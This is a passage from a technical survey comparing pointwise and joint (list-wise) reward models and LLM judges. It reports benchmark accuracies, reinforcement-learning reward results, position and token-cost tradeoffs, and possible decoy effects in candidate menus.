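Li and colleagues also tested the models on five existing benchmarks after training them only on ordinary decisions. The table shows the accuracy of the best pointwise model and the best joint model on the larger tasks. For web pages, it counts only cases where the right element was on the menu.

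| Task | Best pointwise | Best joint |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a tool for a situation | 82.3% | 85.0% |
| Choose among similar tools | 74.8% | 76.7% |
| Choose a software function | 91.1% | 93.4% |
| Decide whether the functions can handle a request | 60.9% | 75.9% |
| Choose a web page element from up to 16 | 23.2% | 26.3% |
| Choose a web page element from up to 64 | 16.4% | 15.3% |
| Choose an action in the Open-Jev benchmark | 62.6% | 41.6% |
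| Give a rating in the Open-Jev benchmark | 62.3% | 56.9% |

Joint models led by 2 to 3 points when choosing tools and functions. The two largest gaps in the table probably have little to do with comparing candidates. In the task with a 15-point gap, the only options are "yes" and "no", and "yes" is correct 16.5% of the time. The best joint model chose "yes" 26% of the time and the best pointwise model 39%, so the joint model's lead came mainly from a better threshold for choosing "yes".

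The 21-point gap in the other direction comes largely from a video game. Every step offers the same seven actions, and the correct one is nearly always to run and jump to the right. The pointwise models chose that action 89.5% of the time, while the joint models never did. The joint model that answered with a letter kept choosing the letters of other actions. In a geometry task, where the correct action varied more, the gap between a pointwise model and that joint model was 9 points.

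Letter labels also caused problems on long menus. The joint model that answered with a letter or similar label fell from 26.3% with up to 16 web page elements to 8.5% with up to 64, but 40 of the 64 labels were not in its training data. Another joint model, which scored the candidates directly, got 15.3%, close to the best pointwise model.

These benchmark results come from one training run per model. When Li and colleagues devoted half the training data to the median and duplicate tasks and averaged three runs, the joint model's lead over one pointwise model on the software-function benchmark fell from 12 points to 2. The small gaps in the table are therefore weak evidence for either approach.

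### Scoring every answer in one pass

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, built a joint reward model for questions about images and videos. Its input contains the question, the image or video, and all the answers, separated by markers. The model computes each answer's score from its internal state at the end of that answer. Training raises the softmax share of the best answer, as with ordinary reward models, but an answer's score can also depend on the answers before it.

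The researchers compared this model with one that was trained on the same 73,000 examples but scored each answer separately. The average covers six benchmarks, four with pairs of answers and two with sets of four.

| Base model | Scoring | Average | Sets of four, images | Sets of four, videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-4B | joint | 64.8% | 52.5% | 47.1% |
| Molmo2-4B | separate | 54.0% | 41.2% | 37.6% |
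| Qwen3-VL-4B | joint | 65.1% | 58.8% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | separate | 63.0% | 49.6% | 40.6% |

Joint scoring was 7 to 11 points more accurate than separate scoring on sets of four candidates. Results on pairs were mixed, and with Qwen3-VL-4B, separate scoring did better on three of the four benchmarks.

Menu-dependent preferences cannot explain the gains on sets of four. For the images, people had ranked eight answers, and the researchers sampled four of them, keeping the order. For the videos, the researchers built one ranking per question from votes on pairs, after removing cycles. The correct order of two answers therefore never depended on which other answers were in the set, and a perfect pointwise scorer would have got every set right. The joint model may have judged the answers better because it could compare them, or because it trained on whole sets instead of pairs.

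This design is also limited because the model reads from left to right. The first answer's score cannot depend on any other answer, and the second's can depend only on the first. If the median task lists 2 and 5 first and the changing number last, 2 and 5 get the same scores in both menus, so the model must choose wrongly in one of them, as a pointwise scorer would. The joint models of Li and colleagues avoid this because they choose only after reading the full list.

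A chatbot can also read all the answers and name the best. Yang and colleagues tested thirteen models on sets of four answers, comparing this method with judging all six pairs and counting wins. On the image questions, picking directly was better for five models and worse for eight, with changes from −18.8 to +6.7 points. On the videos, it was better for eight and worse for four. The largest drops came from R1-Reward, which normally compares two answers at a time. GPT-5's accuracy changed by less than half a point on either benchmark, so it was about as accurate with one call as with six.

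### Joint judging as a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a language model often writes several answers to each prompt, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Comparing the answers with each other is a natural way to score them. Liu and colleagues tried several scoring methods, all with Qwen3-32B as the judge. The table shows the trained models' scores on Arena-Hard.

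| Reward | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.1 | 49.2 |
| Separate scores | 48.4 | 50.2 |
| One ranking of the whole list | 49.4 | 50.8 |
| Share of wins over all pairs | 51.6 | 51.9 |
| All pairs, with conflicting verdicts removed | 52.9 | 52.5 |

Ranking the whole list did slightly better than scoring each candidate separately, but the difference was no larger than the typical variation between training runs. Judging all pairs did better than either, but took much more computation. Qwen3-14B scored 51.6 both when the cycles were left in and when a random verdict was removed from each one.

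List-wise judging had a clearer benefit in *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026). A model attempted each image problem eight times, and a program checked the final answers. A judge then ranked the reasoning of all the correct attempts in one call, with ties allowed. Each correct attempt earned one point for every attempt ranked below it and half a point for every tie. The researchers divided this total by the number of other correct attempts and subtracted the group's average, so weak reasoning lowered the reward even when the final answer was right.

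When the judge read the attempts together during training, 54.7% of the trained model's answers were correct and had reasoning that supported them. This compares with 52.3% when the judge scored attempts separately and 47.4% when training rewarded only correct final answers. But the judge that scored attempts separately also scored the wrong ones, so reading attempts together may not explain the whole difference between the two judges.

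Jia and colleagues also ran each judging method four times on the same attempts. The average variance of the rewards was 0.026 with separate scores and 0.016 with rankings. The ranking rewards may have varied less partly because wrong attempts always get zero.

Yang and colleagues used their joint reward model to train Molmo2-4B on four answers per prompt. Molmo2-4B's win rate on WildVision, a test of open-ended questions about images, rose from 54.6% to 60.2%. Training with a reward model that scored each answer separately raised it to 55.8%. The joint reward model was also more accurate on sets of four answers, which could explain the larger gain even if relative scores have no special benefit.

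As in Tang and Feng's experiments, none of these results directly measures selection.

### Position and length

Unlike a pointwise scorer, a joint scorer may score an answer differently depending on its position in the list. Yang and colleagues shuffled the answers during training to keep the model from learning to favour one position, but an answer's score can still change with the order because different answers come before it.

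Developers can repeat the joint reading with the answers in different orders and average the results. Li and colleagues used up to four rotations of the list, which they say reduces the effect of order but doesn't remove it. Putting each of sixteen answers in every position once takes sixteen calls. The model reads all sixteen answers in each call, for a total of 256, more than the 240 it would read when comparing every pair once. Li and colleagues' design that compares separate summaries avoids this problem because it ignores order, but it was the one that failed to learn a general way to compare answers.

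The savings from a joint reading depend mostly on the length of the prompt. Suppose a video takes up 12,000 tokens, the small units that language models process, and each of four answers takes up 100. Scoring the answers separately means processing 48,400 tokens, while scoring them together means processing 12,400, or 3.9 times fewer. Yang and colleagues measured a speed-up of up to 3.9 times for four answers about videos and about 2 times for images. The time for a joint reading stayed nearly constant from 2 to 16 answers per video, though they tested accuracy only up to four.

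Most chatbot questions are short and their answers long. For a 100-token question with sixteen 400-token answers, scoring the answers separately requires processing 8,000 tokens, while scoring them together requires 6,500. Even this small reduction may not save computation, because the computation needed to relate tokens to each other grows faster than the length of the text. Separate scores are also easier to reuse. If the system generates a seventeenth answer, a pointwise scorer needs to process only that one, while a joint scorer has to process the whole list again.

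A compromise is to score all sixteen answers separately and compare only the top four in pairs. This takes 22 calls instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. It works only if the best answer reaches the top four, so it can correct small errors in the separate scores but not large ones.

### Decoys and near-copies in the list

Seeing the other candidates can also bias a scorer's choice. In the jumper example, adding a near-copy of answer A that omits the hot-water warning could make a joint scorer prefer A to B. Language models acting as judges have shown effects of this kind, but none of the joint-scorer experiments in this section tested whether adding a decoy changes the pick.

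Even a joint scorer that predicts people's choices perfectly could select a worse answer when the menu contains near-copies. In the earlier example where two near-copies split a 60% majority, it could learn to return the minority's answer from the full menu and the majority's answer when only one near-copy is present. Both predictions would be right, but the switch would not help a user who sees only one answer.

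Training on rankings that don't change with the menu, like those for the image and video questions, would make a joint scorer less likely to learn this. Developers could also add decoys and near-copies to training sets without changing which of the original answers counts as best. The median experiment shows that a joint scorer can learn to use the menu when a tenth of its training examples require it. Nobody in these studies tried teaching a joint scorer to ignore candidates that carry no useful information.

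Researchers could test for the problem by taking sets where people agree which of two answers is better, adding a decoy, and counting how often the scorer reverses its order of those two answers. They should compare this with how often the order reverses when they add an unrelated answer or only shuffle the list. Otherwise they could mistake sensitivity to position for a decoy effect.
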